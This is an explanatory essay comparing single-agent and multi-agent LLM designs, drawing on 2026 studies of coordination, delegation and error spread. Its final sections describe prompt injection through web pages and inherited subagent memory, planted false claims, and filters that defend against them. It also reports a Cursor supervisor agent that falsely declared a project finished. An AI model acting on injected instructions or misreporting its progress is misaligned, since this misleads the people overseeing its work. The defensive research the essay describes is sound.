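
In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) capped thinking tokens, the text a model writes while working toward an answer, and gave a single agent the same total allowance as each group of agents. Answering the questions required linking several facts, for example to find the birthplace of a film's director. The agents had no tools.

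Tran and Kiela tested five kinds of group. In one, a planner split the question into subtasks for parallel workers and another agent combined the answers, which is ordinary delegation. In another, two agents answered separately and criticized each other before an aggregator gave the final answer. These are the average scores over four models and two sets of questions:

| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Parallel subtasks | Debate |
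| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 100 | 29.0% | 32.2% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 39.9% | 42.0% |

Debate beat parallel subtasks at all six budgets that Tran and Kiela tried, including the three not in the table. This is one of the clearer results in favor of letting agents respond to each other. But from 500 tokens up, the single agent had a higher average than either. The groups' lead over the single agent at 100 tokens doesn't mean much, because Tran and Kiela found that budget too small for useful reasoning in any arrangement.

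Their explanation comes from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context that a single agent has, and M the messages that agents write from that context. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary of a document can't contain more information about the answer than the document does. An agent that reads the whole context should therefore do at least as well as one that reads only messages about it.

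This argument makes two assumptions. One is that all the information in the messages comes from C. This is true when agents only think about a question, but not when they have tools. In the login review, the security reviewer and the speed reviewer run different tests and read different files, so together they learn things that no agent had in its context at the start. Ten subagents can also read more than fits in one context window. Tran and Kiela's experiment left out this benefit of delegation, and they note that their results don't cover agents with tools.

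The other assumption is that a single agent makes full use of its context. Tran and Kiela tested this by damaging the context and comparing a single agent with a chain of agents that each did one step and passed a message to the next. They used one model, Qwen3-30B, with 1,000 thinking tokens. When they replaced 30% of the words or word fragments with random ones, the single agent still did better. At 70%, the chain did clearly better. Masking the text gave a similar pattern. But when they added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, which is closer to what fills a real agent's context, the single agent stayed ahead throughout. Separate agents seem to help more when much of the context is corrupted than when it contains irrelevant text.

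In their comparison of individual answers with Gemini 2.5 Flash, only the single agent was right on 124 questions, and only the chain was right on 72. The chain considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which sometimes helped it find an answer the single agent missed, but it also tended to drift from the question. In 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, the correct answer appeared in the chain's reasoning but not in its final answer. The single agent made the same mistake in 9 of the 72 questions that only the chain got right.

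### Weak orchestrators and robots without one

In a centralized group, that responsibility falls on the orchestrator. In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied failures in systems for research, coding, web browsing and document search. They traced 32.4% to the agents that carried out the subtasks and most of the rest to the orchestrator.

They then tried different models as the orchestrator of seven other agents on 679 tasks. To see where each one went wrong, they built these tasks backward from known answers, so that every intermediate step had a result they could check. They also tracked the orchestrator's uncertainty about which agent to call next, using entropy:

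H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of calling agent i. H is 0 when the orchestrator is certain which agent to call and about 2.8 when all seven are equally likely. In Zhu and colleagues' model, this uncertainty falls as the orchestrator makes progress on the task but tends to rise as the agents' answers fill its context. Their curve has six adjustable parameters, so a good fit only weakly supports the model. Their more practical finding is that models that reason well on their own often made poor orchestrators, which they attribute to the crowded context.

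Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in centralized groups on web search. The group scored 19% with GPT-5 as the orchestrator and the smaller GPT-5 nano as the subagents, and 21% with the roles reversed. Pairs of Anthropic and Google models showed the same pattern, with gaps of five points. One possible explanation is that strong reasoning doesn't make a model good at orchestrating, so a strong model may be more useful as a subagent even if orchestrators cause most failures. But the gaps are small, and Cognition had trouble when it put a weak model in charge, so these results don't justify using the cheapest model as the orchestrator.

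Robot teams are a more natural case for decentralization, because no single robot can see everything. In *DynaHMRC*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) argue that a central planner has to take in reports from every robot, so its context gets more crowded as the team grows. In their system, a language model controls each robot. The robots describe what they can do, propose ways to divide the work and bid to be leader, much like bidding in the contract net. They then vote for a leader, which suggests a plan, and each robot adjusts its own actions as it goes.

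In one example, the goal changes from fetching a phone to fetching an apple. One robot takes the phone off the tray while another finds an apple in the refrigerator. A third has been searching elsewhere and can't enter the bathroom, so it asks the others to look there. A parent agent could relay all this, but the robots can react to what they see without waiting for the parent.

Yu and colleagues tested the system on three families of tasks in which goals, team members, forbidden areas or permitted actions changed partway through. They report that it succeeded more often than strong alternatives, with fewer actions and messages. The system also includes regular group discussions and has robots review their own progress, so the gain may not come from decentralization alone. Its elected leader also makes it a mixed scheme. These tests are a useful contrast to the question-answering tests because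 the information starts out in different places and the robots have to communicate it.

### What developers advise

Developers mostly recommend trying the simpler options first. In *The Code Agent Orchestra*, Osmani suggests that people who want several coding agents start with subagents. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* recommends starting with a single agent. Anthropic has seen teams spend months on elaborate groups of agents before finding that better instructions for one agent worked just as well. In its tests, groups typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks.

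In Anthropic's experience, the main benefit of running agents in parallel is that they cover more ground. Running in parallel is faster than doing the same work in sequence, but a group often takes longer than a single agent because it does much more work.

Anthropic also finds that groups help when different parts of a job need different tools or conflicting instructions. It suggests that an agent with more than about 20 tools may struggle to choose between them, and that specialists with fewer tools each can help. Kim and colleagues found signs that groups do worse on tasks with many tools, but they kept the tools the same in every arrangement, so they didn't test that kind of specialization. Their finding also lost significance under the stricter statistical test (p = 0.205). Anthropic suggests that, before splitting an agent, developers try letting it search for tools as it needs them,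 which can cut token use by up to 85%.

When a job needs several agents, Anthropic advises dividing it by the context each part requires instead of by type of work. An agent that writes a feature should usually write its tests too, because it already knows how the feature works. When Anthropic used separate agents for planning, writing, testing and reviewing code, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. The group in the crafting example similarly divided one short job into research, checking and execution. A separate agent that only runs tests and reports the results is an exception, since it needs little of the history.

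Anthropic advises starting with delegation and adding shared state where agents have to work closely together. The controlled tests provide little evidence for or against this advice, because none of them gave agents a long job in which timely messages could save much work.

Anthropic has also started advising developers to remove parts of their systems as models improve. Its *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports that letting Claude Opus 4.6 start subagents improved its results on BrowseComp by 2.8% over the best single-agent runs. That is much smaller than the 90.2% gain of a year earlier, although the two figures come from different tests.

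Single agents have become much better at managing their own context. Anthropic tested several models on BrowseComp with the same setup, letting each summarize its earlier work when its context filled up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43%, Opus 4.5 scored 68% and Opus 4.6 scored 84%. Moonshot's single agent similarly made up most of the gap to its group of agents by discarding old history. Both results weaken one of the main reasons for delegating.

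In a workshop, Anthropic (2026) had developers take apart an inventory agent with 402 lines of instructions and decide what belonged in a tool, a subagent or a skill (a set of instructions that an agent loads only when it needs them). The developers reran their tests after every change. According to *Agent Decomposition*, a summary by zhbchao (2026), the original agent had too many tools and several subagents whose work was hard to inspect. The new version replaced most of these with skills and general tools for running code, and kept one subagent for a job that still benefited from a separate context.

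## Groups of agents on long or shared projects

On a job that lasts hours or days, unlike the short tasks in the controlled tests, one agent can discover something early enough for the others to use, or break something they depend on. Anthropic ran two such jobs in its August 2026 study, and several companies have described longer runs.

### A search for security flaws

Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instructions to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all could post on a shared forum. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. Google now offers a similar arrangement in its coding tool Antigravity. *Swarm (/swarm)* describes named agents that split a task and coordinate on a message board, and a verifier that checks their work.

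Anthropic compared the forum group with a method it also uses in its own security work, in which each agent searches an assigned piece of code and never communicates with the others. These are the results with the model Claude Mythos Preview:

| | Agents with a forum | Separately assigned agents |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
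| Where they looked | Anywhere in the projects | Core directories |

The forum group found almost 13 times as many flaws with about four times as many tokens. But the last row makes this comparison much weaker. Anthropic had told the separate agents to focus on each project's core directories, which hold its main code, and about half of the flaws the forum group found were outside them. The separate agents would have had little chance of finding those flaws even with a forum.

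In the core directories alone, the forum group found roughly 133 flaws, or 4.9 per million tokens. Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable on this measure. The forum group may have done somewhat better than this suggests, because its 27 million tokens include those used to search elsewhere. But Anthropic reports only one run of each method, so the gap between 4.9 and 3.2 could easily be chance.

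The small overlap is more informative. Both methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so the forum group missed 9 of the 21 that the separate agents found, despite using far more tokens. Using both methods would find more flaws than using either one. The forum group also kept finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate, while its agents built tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaw. That suggests they weren't mostly repeating each other's work, though the 15 projects may just have had plenty of flaws left to find. To measure what the forum contributed, Anthropic would have to run 45 agents with the same freedom to search anywhere but no forum.

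### Building a game with up to 80 agents

When agents search for flaws, one agent missing a flaw doesn't spoil another's work, but when they build software, the parts have to work together. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy browser game. Each group had a forum and a shared code repository.

An agent adds code to the shared version by opening a pull request, a proposed change that an agent can then merge. Anthropic measured the fraction of pull requests that the agents had merged by the end, and how much they worked on the same files. If s_f is the share of file f that an agent wrote itself, its code sharing is

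Σ s_f (1 − s_f) / Σ s_f

An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores 0.18, because the file it mostly wrote counts for more. An agent that works only in its own files scores 0.

| Model | Merged pull requests | Work on the same files |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Few, especially in large groups | Some, with frequent conflicts |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most | Very little |
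| Sonnet 5 | Most | More than the other newer models |

In groups of 80, the Opus 4.6 agents opened 980 pull requests and the Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876, but they closed few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. The Opus 4.8 agents and the Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts mainly by not working in the same files. Anthropic recommends this to users of Claude Code teams, but here it also meant that the agents hardly worked together. Only the Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged most of their work.

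None of the resulting games was good. They didn't run at human speed, and they were confusing and hard to learn. The merge figures measure only how well agents fit their changes together, and a group could do that well and still build a bad game.

Anthropic also varied the instructions, but this made little difference. In one version it told the agents to form teams and work together, and in another it specified the teams, such as programming, art direction and play testing. In a third it named one agent the CEO and told the others to take assignments from it.

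Anthropic doesn't explain why, but the likely reason is that naming a CEO changed only the text the agents read. Each agent could still post on the forum and propose any change it liked, and it kept running even when the CEO had given it nothing to do. In a delegation system, the program enforces the hierarchy and delivers each result to the parent. Here, the CEO had to read the forum or the code to learn what the others had done, as every other agent did. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether delegation would have produced a better game.

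### Four agents with different facts

In another of Anthropic's experiments, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favored the worse option, but individual agents held other facts that should have changed the decision. For example, all four might know that one candidate claims more experience, but only one agent might know that the candidate made up part of it. Psychologists call this setup a hidden profile and have used it to study groups of people.

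The agents discussed the decision and then voted. Over 400 trials per model, groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on the other models. A single agent with all the facts scored near 100%.

If all four agents voted at random between the two options, the better one would win a majority 31% of the time, rather than 50%, because four voters can tie. Most of the models did about as well as guessing or worse. The single agent's score shows that the decision was easy once all the facts were in one context. The groups failed to get the decisive fact from one agent to the others and to act on it. Anthropic compares this to human groups, in which people don't mention what only they know, or stop pressing it once the others agree with one another.

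A parent agent could be in the same position as the single agent if its subagents returned all their facts. If they returned only recommendations, the parent would get several votes for the wrong candidate and no sign of a problem. Anthropic didn't test delegation here, but the result suggests that for this kind of decision, what agents pass on matters more than whether they can talk. Making agents more willing to believe a lone dissenter would help, but it would also make them easier to fool with false reports, which the next section covers.

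### A compiler built without messages

Some long projects have gone well with almost no communication between agents. In the project mentioned earlier, which Carlini describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, 16 agents claimed tasks through text files and could not message each other. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, which cost just under $20,000. The resulting 100,000-line compiler can build the Linux operating system for three types of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. But the programs it produces run slowly, and it needs an existing compiler, GCC, for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs.

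A simple program kept each agent working by starting a new session with an empty context whenever the previous one ended. The new session read the project's notes, usually picked what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem, claimed it and worked on it. This worked well while the tests showed many separate failures, because each agent could take a different one. Once nearly all the tests passed, each agent tried to compile a different small program.

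The 16 agents got stuck when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Compiling it is one large task, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. UT Austin teaches this as an example of how one dependency can block all the agents.

Carlini solved the problem by changing the test so that GCC compiled most of the kernel's files and the agents' compiler compiled only a random selection. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to involve that selection. Different agents tested different selections, so they found different bugs and could work in parallel again.

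Messages would probably have helped less. The agents could have told each other that they were all fixing the same bug, and 15 of them could have stopped. But those 15 would have had nothing else to do until someone found a way to expose the other bugs. Dividing the work was the hard part. The project had no parent agent to do it, and Carlini did it instead. He also gave some agents special jobs, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation.

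The compiler agents ran on Opus 4.6, one of the models that merged few changes in the game experiment. They also had frequent merge conflicts but usually resolved them. The compiler group was smaller than the largest game groups, so size may explain some of the difference. The tests probably mattered too, since they gave each agent a separate problem and a clear way to check whether it was solved.

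### Cursor's change from equals to planners

Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, first tried agents of equal status but abandoned this. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes how the agents coordinated through one shared file. Each agent checked what the others were doing, locked the file, claimed a task and updated its status. Agents often held the lock too long or failed to release it, so 20 agents got about as much done as two or three.

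Carlini's locks worked better, probably because each one covered a single task. An agent that found one task locked could take another, whereas Cursor's agents all needed the same file. Cursor later let agents read the file freely and rejected a write only if the file had changed since the agent read it. Agents then waited less but still chose small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the difficult parts of the project.

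Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes several more designs that Cursor went through. In one, a planner wrote a complete plan, a lead agent gave out the work, and a judge decided whether another round was necessary, but each round had to wait for the slowest worker. In the next design, one agent planned and supervised continuously, but it had too many jobs. It stopped workers at odd times, did their work itself, and announced that the project was finished when it wasn't.

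The final design is a tree. A root planner divides the project but writes no code. It can give part of the project to a subplanner, which can divide that part further. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code and returns a single report to the planner that requested it. Workers don't communicate with each other.

This is delegate-and-return with two useful changes. First, a worker's report includes its concerns, unexpected findings and any departures from the task, which ordinary returns often leave out. Second, a planner that has finished still receives late reports and can start more work in response. The planner therefore doesn't have to get everything right in its first briefs.

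Cursor used this system to build a web browser in about a week. Hundreds of workers ran at once, and at the peak they made about 1,000 commits, or saved changes, per hour. Cursor removed an agent that checked and combined all the work, because every change had to wait for it. It also stopped requiring each commit to be free of errors, because one small error could halt progress while many agents left their own tasks to fix it. These changes made the system faster, but they left a small, steady number of errors that someone has to clean up before release. Lin later acknowledged that the browser was far from polished software.

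### Shared documents inside a tree

Cursor has since compared an old and a new version of its system by having each try to recreate SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual (Lin, *Agent swarms and the new model economics*). The agents had no internet access and didn't know about the tests Cursor would use to grade their work. Both versions had planners and workers and ran on the same models.

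After four hours, the new version passed 73% to 85% of the tests, depending on the models, compared with 11% to 77% for the old version. Every group using the new version eventually passed the full suite.

The difference was largest with the model Grok 4.5. In two hours, the old version made 68,000 commits, about 70 times the new version's pace, but many of these undid or repeated other agents' work. The old version had more than 70,000 merge conflicts by the time Cursor paused it, while the new version had fewer than 1,000 in four hours. In the old version's run, 1,173 agents edited the same file, and the project ended up with three separate packages for handling database queries.

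Many of Cursor's changes gave agents better ways to share decisions without talking to each other. Planners now record design choices in shared documents, and code that depends on a choice has to link to the document. If two agents' changes conflict, a third agent merges them. Agents also keep a short "Field Guide" of surprising discoveries, and every new agent starts with the guide's index in context. This partly answers Cognition's objection that parallel agents make conflicting decisions, because agents can now look up more of each other's decisions.

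Cursor also lets an agent break shared code on purpose when the design needs to change, and the agent leaves a comment explaining the change. Any code that relied on the old design then fails to compile, and an agent working on that code finds the comment when it looks into the error. The comment is in effect a message to every agent affected by the change, and the sender doesn't need to know who they are.

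Cursor's results show that a tree of agents can benefit from shared information even when its workers never exchange messages. But Cursor made all these changes together and added new layers of review, so it's unclear which ones helped most.

Using GPT-5.5 for every agent cost $10,565, while using Opus 4.8 to plan and the cheaper Composer 2.5 to do the work cost $1,339. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that the GPT-5.5 run also used far more tokens (14.7 billion compared with 2.6 billion), although it attributes the gap in cost between the two sets of workers almost entirely to the models' prices. Cursor didn't try cheap planners with expensive workers, the arrangement that did slightly better in Kim and colleagues' web-search test.

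### Ten thousand agents on one proof

By far the largest of these groups worked on mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how agents solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI divided the agents into groups whose members could communicate with each other. The group that found the solution had about 10,000 agents running at once.

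The groups started with different versions of the problem, and some had to find a proof while others had to find a disproof. The design combined free communication within each group with a central relay between groups, run by OpenAI. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem in about 50 hours, OpenAI gave their solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. It later used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and put them into new prompts, including those for the group that succeeded.

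The agents found the solution after 88 hours. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. A mesh of 10,000 agents has about 50 million pairs. If each message went to one agent, at most about 5% of those pairs wrote to each other directly.

OpenAI doesn't describe what the messages contained or whether the agents chose leaders and formed smaller teams. The run is impressive evidence that a very large group of communicating agents can make progress, but OpenAI had no comparable group without messaging, so the run doesn't show how much of the progress came from communication.

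### Whether training will replace these designs

In August 2025, Epoch AI explained why it expected training to replace elaborate prompts and fixed roles. As tasks get longer, the time saved by working in parallel becomes more valuable, but parallel agents need to avoid interfering with each other and to share what they learn. Epoch AI expected models to learn to do both through training, much as they had learned to reason without prompts such as "let's think step by step". An agent that can see the task should also divide it better than a developer who has to write the rules in advance.

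Epoch AI recognized that cost would limit multi-agent systems, and that these systems need tasks that can be split into parts with little shared context. It believed that most economically important tasks can be split this way. It expected major announcements within a year or two about models trained to coordinate. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 within six months, though Moonshot had trained only the parent agent.

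Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, tested the idea more directly by training small models to message each other. They trained teams of four with no leader or assigned roles. In one task, each agent received a private number, and the team succeeded if any agent submitted a complete sorted list. All the agents received the same reward:

R = S × (1 − 0.25u)

S is 1 if the team succeeds and 0 if it fails, and u is the fraction of its token allowance that it uses. A team that succeeds with half its allowance scores 0.875. Unnecessary messages therefore lower the score a little, but much less than failure does.

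These teams succeeded 93% of the time. By the end of training, about 80% of them had settled on having each agent send its number to everyone once. When Jha and colleagues instead rewarded each agent only for submitting its own correct list, success fell to 13%. Sending a number helped only the other agents, so many learned to wait for the others' numbers and never send their own. Training agents in a group evidently doesn't teach them to cooperate if the reward gives them no reason to help.

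The second task was to find the exit in a branching set of rooms, which any agent could do alone. In teams of four, turning off messages lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points. With messages, teammates explored fewer of the same rooms, and a team of six beat six separately trained agents by about seven points. Jha and colleagues gave both groups of six the same token allowance per agent and matched their training. Anthropic's search for security flaws lacked this kind of controlled comparison. The results support the idea that messages can help agents divide a search.

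The teams also worked with more agents than they had trained with, but teams of 16 struggled to share their numbers. Suppose each number has a 95% chance of reaching a particular agent. That agent gets all the numbers 86% of the time in a team of four, but only 46% of the time in a team of 16. Jha and colleagues ran training only once for each condition and used very small models, so larger models could behave differently. Others can try similar training for about $50 by running the example in *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs*, a guide by kashif, mhassanch and colleagues (2026).

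The larger projects give Epoch AI's prediction mixed support. In Anthropic's game experiment, newer models merged more of their work under the same instructions, as Epoch AI would expect if their training had improved. But Anthropic doesn't say whether those models had practiced working in groups. At Cursor, the same models did much better in a better-designed system. Cursor also found that a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, got into runaway spirals under prompts that had worked for the other models.

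The planners in Cursor's system already decide how many workers to start and how to divide the job, as Epoch AI predicted, but Cursor still fixes the roles of planner and worker. With further training, future models may need less instruction about when to record a decision or ask for help, but they will still need somewhere to record decisions and a way to combine changes when hundreds of agents edit the same code.

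## How mistakes, false reports and conflicts spread

The messages and shared documents that helped agents on long projects can also spread mistakes, because a false statement often looks like a true one to the agent reading it. How far a mistake spreads depends on which agent makes it, which agents read it, and whether any of them can check it.

### One false claim in the login review

Suppose an old design document states that the login service deletes a user's stored login as soon as an administrator locks the account. The service no longer does this. If it still did, the proposed change wouldn't have the security flaw from the earlier examples.

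Under delegation, the security reviewer believes the document and reports that locked accounts are safe. Only the parent reads this report, so the other two reviewers don't pick up the mistake. But the parent may copy it into the final review, which is the only part the developer sees. The parent could catch the mistake by asking for the line of code that deletes the login. The test reviewer could catch it by trying to log in to a locked account, but it doesn't know about the claim and may have no reason to try.

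With free messaging, the security reviewer also tells the other reviewers that locked accounts are safe. The test reviewer was about to test a locked account, which would have exposed the mistake, but skips the test because of the message. If it had already run the test, it could reply that the login still worked. Messaging lets more agents see the claim, and whether they repeat or refute it may depend on a few minutes' difference in timing.

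If the parent reads the document before delegating and states as fact in all three briefs that locked accounts are safe, the reviewers have little reason to test that claim. When none of them reports a problem with locked accounts, the parent may take their silence as confirmation.

### When the parent is wrong

A mistake does much more damage when every agent starts with it. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) added errors to the inputs of six kinds of agent group as they answered questions that require facts from several documents. An error in the task input shared by all the agents lowered accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. An error in only one agent's input lowered it by about 2 to 4 points. In delegation, the shared error is like a mistake that a parent copies into every brief, and the error in one input is like a subagent's misreading.

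In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared errors that start with the coordinator of a star with errors that start with a worker. They built groups with two popular toolkits, LangGraph and CrewAI, and planted an outdated notice in one agent's instructions. The error reached 100% of the group in both toolkits when it started with the coordinator, but the rate was 9.7% with LangGraph and 15.9% with CrewAI when it started with a worker. A worker's mistake can reach the other workers only through the coordinator, which usually didn't pass it on.

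The parent is a single point of failure, but it is also well placed to catch other agents' mistakes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that an orchestrator's failure has wider effects than a worker's, but that the orchestrator can also detect conflicts and missing work because it receives all the results. Agents in a mesh have no central place to check results unless they choose one.

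Subagents can rarely make up for a bad orchestrator. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) point out that subagents generally can't see the whole task, so they can't tell whether the orchestrator has divided it badly. An agent can also make an earlier mistake worse while doing its own job properly. In an invented example, an agent that forecasts demand misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". Relying on that number, another agent orders materials for 105,000 units, a third rearranges the factory's schedule, and a fourth books trucks and warehouses.

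Adding subagents doesn't automatically protect against mistakes. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) compares a tree of agents with a circuit made of unreliable parts. An engineer can make such a circuit more reliable by having several parts compute the same thing and taking the majority result. But subagents in a tree usually do different tasks, and the final answer needs all of them to be right. If ten subagents each have a 95% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, all ten are right only about 60% of the time. A parent can give the same task to several subagents, but the work is then done several times.

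### A model of how errors spread

Xie and colleagues model an error much like an infection. They follow one false claim through a group and track which agents adopt it, meaning that they state it as fact or rely on it. The model uses these quantities:

- **sᵢ(t)** is the probability that agent i holds the claim in round t.
- **A** is a table of the links between agents. Its entry aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i reads what agent j writes, and 0 otherwise.
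- **β** is the probability that an agent holding the claim passes it to a particular reader in one round.
- **δ** is the probability that an agent holding the claim drops it in one round, whether by checking it, correcting itself or forgetting it.
- **ρ(A)**, the spectral radius of A, measures how strongly the pattern of links can multiply a claim from one round to the next. Mathematically, it is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of A.

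Each agent's probability changes as follows:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − Πⱼ (1 − β aᵢⱼ sⱼ(t))]

The part before the plus sign covers an agent that already holds the claim and keeps it. The rest covers an agent that doesn't hold the claim yet and adopts it from at least one of the agents it reads. The product Πⱼ is the chance that none of those agents passes the claim on.

While few agents hold the claim, the expression in square brackets is close to β times the sum of aᵢⱼsⱼ(t). The claim's spread through the group then changes each round by a factor of about

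1 − δ + βρ(A)

This is greater than 1 when βρ(A) > δ. Early errors then grow, because agents pass the claim on faster than they drop it.

In a mesh of ten agents, each agent has nine readers, so ρ is 9. In a star of ten agents, the parent has nine readers, but each subagent's only reader is the parent. A claim that starts with the parent can reach all nine subagents in one round, but in the next round they can only pass it back. Its reach multiplies by 9 over two rounds, or by √9 = 3 per round, so ρ is 3.

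Now let β, the chance of passing on a mistake, be 0.1 and δ be 0.5 for the same agents in both networks. In the star, βρ is 0.3, which is less than δ, so the error shrinks by about 20% per round. In the mesh, βρ is 0.9, which is more than δ, so the error grows by about 40% per round until few agents are left to adopt it.

### What happened in real groups

To fit the model, Xie and colleagues gave one agent a random codeword and counted how many of the others repeated it. They used groups of five agents, with five rounds per run and 20 runs for each arrangement. In the chain, each agent could read only the one before it. The values of ρ and βρ follow from the links and the fitted β:

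| Arrangement | β | δ | ρ | βρ | Agents reached by the end |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Star | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 1.34 | 100% |
| Mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 1.48 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 92% |

In the illustration, the error fades in the star because agents drop it half the time, but the real agents almost never dropped the codeword. Their drop rate, δ, is so close to zero that βρ is far above it in both the star and the mesh, so the difference in their links no longer determines whether the error grows.

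The illustration also assumes that β is the same in both networks. In the experiment it was nearly twice as high in the star as in the mesh, perhaps because agents give more weight to a message from a single coordinator than to one of several messages from equals. The codeword spread to everyone quickly through the hub and more slowly in the mesh, although βρ is slightly higher for the mesh.

The chain is an even clearer exception. Its ρ is 0 because a claim can't return to an agent that has already passed it on, so the rule predicts no sustained growth. The codeword still reached 92% of the agents because nearly every agent passed it to the next, so five agents in a row can all make the same mistake without feedback between them.

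This experiment is limited because a random codeword isn't a mistake, so the agents had no reason to drop it. But Xie and colleagues also found δ between 0 and 0.02 when they fitted the model to logs of attacks with meaningful false claims.

They also tested six toolkits, two for each arrangement, by planting an outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions. Each group had three or four agents, and some groups included a reviewer. The error reached every agent in five toolkits and 89% of agents in the sixth, LangChain, which was one of the two chains. It spread through both meshes within three steps, so errors don't always build up slowly in decentralized groups. However, agents tend to follow their standing instructions, so the planted notice probably spread more easily than an ordinary mistake would.

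Toolkits that link agents in the same pattern also behaved very differently. Xie and colleagues inserted a single false message, worded to fit the task, into groups built with each toolkit. It corrupted 98% to 100% of the final results with LangGraph but only 32% to 52% with CrewAI, even though both groups were star-shaped. They attribute the gap to how each toolkit routes and reuses messages. They offer their growth rule as a heuristic for early analysis and not as a guarantee. *From Local Errors to System Failures* also suggests that a single number is a poor predictor of how groups respond to errors. A simple scalar estimate had a rank correlation of at most 0.27 with what happened, while the best of the four methods tested reached at least 0.83.

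Fewer links between agents can protect a group from errors, but they also block useful information. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) put traceable pieces of information into groups of agents and measured how much survived. With GPT-4.1 mini, 96% to 100% survived where agents could reach each other directly, compared with 78% in a branching tree and 50% in a layout where several paths converged. A tree that loses a false claim would lose a warning about it in the same way. Earlier experiments summarized in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) suggest that moderately sparse links hold back errors and still let useful information through.

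### Instructions planted in a web page

Some false claims come from people who want to misdirect agents. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in a web page, document or message that an agent will read. These instructions enter the same context window as the agent's brief, and the agent may follow them.

Suppose one worker reads such a page. Under delegation, the instructions can normally reach the rest of the group only through the result the worker returns to its parent. The parent may accept that result as normal, put it in the final answer, or copy it into the next round of briefs. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) includes this case, in which one compromised agent's output taints the combined result, and found that attacks passing between agents succeeded 31% of the time.

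With free messaging, the worker can write to every other agent before the parent detects a problem. The recipients get a message from a teammate, and it may not show that the content came from an unknown web page. One of them may be able to do things the worker can't, such as edit files. If the worker posts to a forum, agents that join hours later can still read the instructions.

A subagent's context disappears when it finishes, which limits the spread of problems to some extent. But Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) show in *When Child Inherits* that when a parent copies its memory to a new subagent, it can also copy malicious instructions or outdated information. They demonstrated this in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent program, and confirmed their results with models from five other companies. A fork has this weakness by design because it starts with its parent's whole conversation. Cai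 and colleagues suggest giving a subagent only the parts of memory that its role requires, but this brings back the risk of leaving out something it needs.

The safest arrangement also depends on the attack. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of agents whose own users made harmful requests, and found that no arrangement was safest for every kind of task.

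Xie and colleagues filtered the messages between agents without changing the links. Their filter splits each message into single claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It blocks claims that contradict those and sends them back to the agent for correction. Depending on the setting, it can also look up uncertain claims in a collection of facts. The filter kept the false claim out of the final result in 89% to 94% of runs, while asking agents to review their own messages kept it out in only 32%.

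The filter used roughly 1.7 to 4.5 times as many tokens per usable result as self-review. Xie and colleagues also built the collection of facts themselves, which may make checking easier than it would be on an unfamiliar job. When the filter looked for false claims but didn't block them, only 3% of runs stayed clean, about the same as with no filter.

### A source that lies

An agent with several sources can sometimes detect a lie without a filter. In its August study, Anthropic had an agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. Each scout reported part of the truth, and their reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, so it had to notice that one source kept contradicting the others.

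As the scout lied more often, accuracy on route decisions stayed near 85% for Claude Mythos 5 but fell to 62% for the Sonnet models. Newer models generally came closer to the best possible score.

The false report was exposed because other scouts' messages covered some of the same ground and could be compared with it. Free messaging made no difference here, because the four scouts never wrote to each other. Four subagents returning results to a parent would have worked just as well, provided their tasks overlapped. A parent that gives every subagent a different task would have no reports to compare, and could trust a lying subagent indefinitely.

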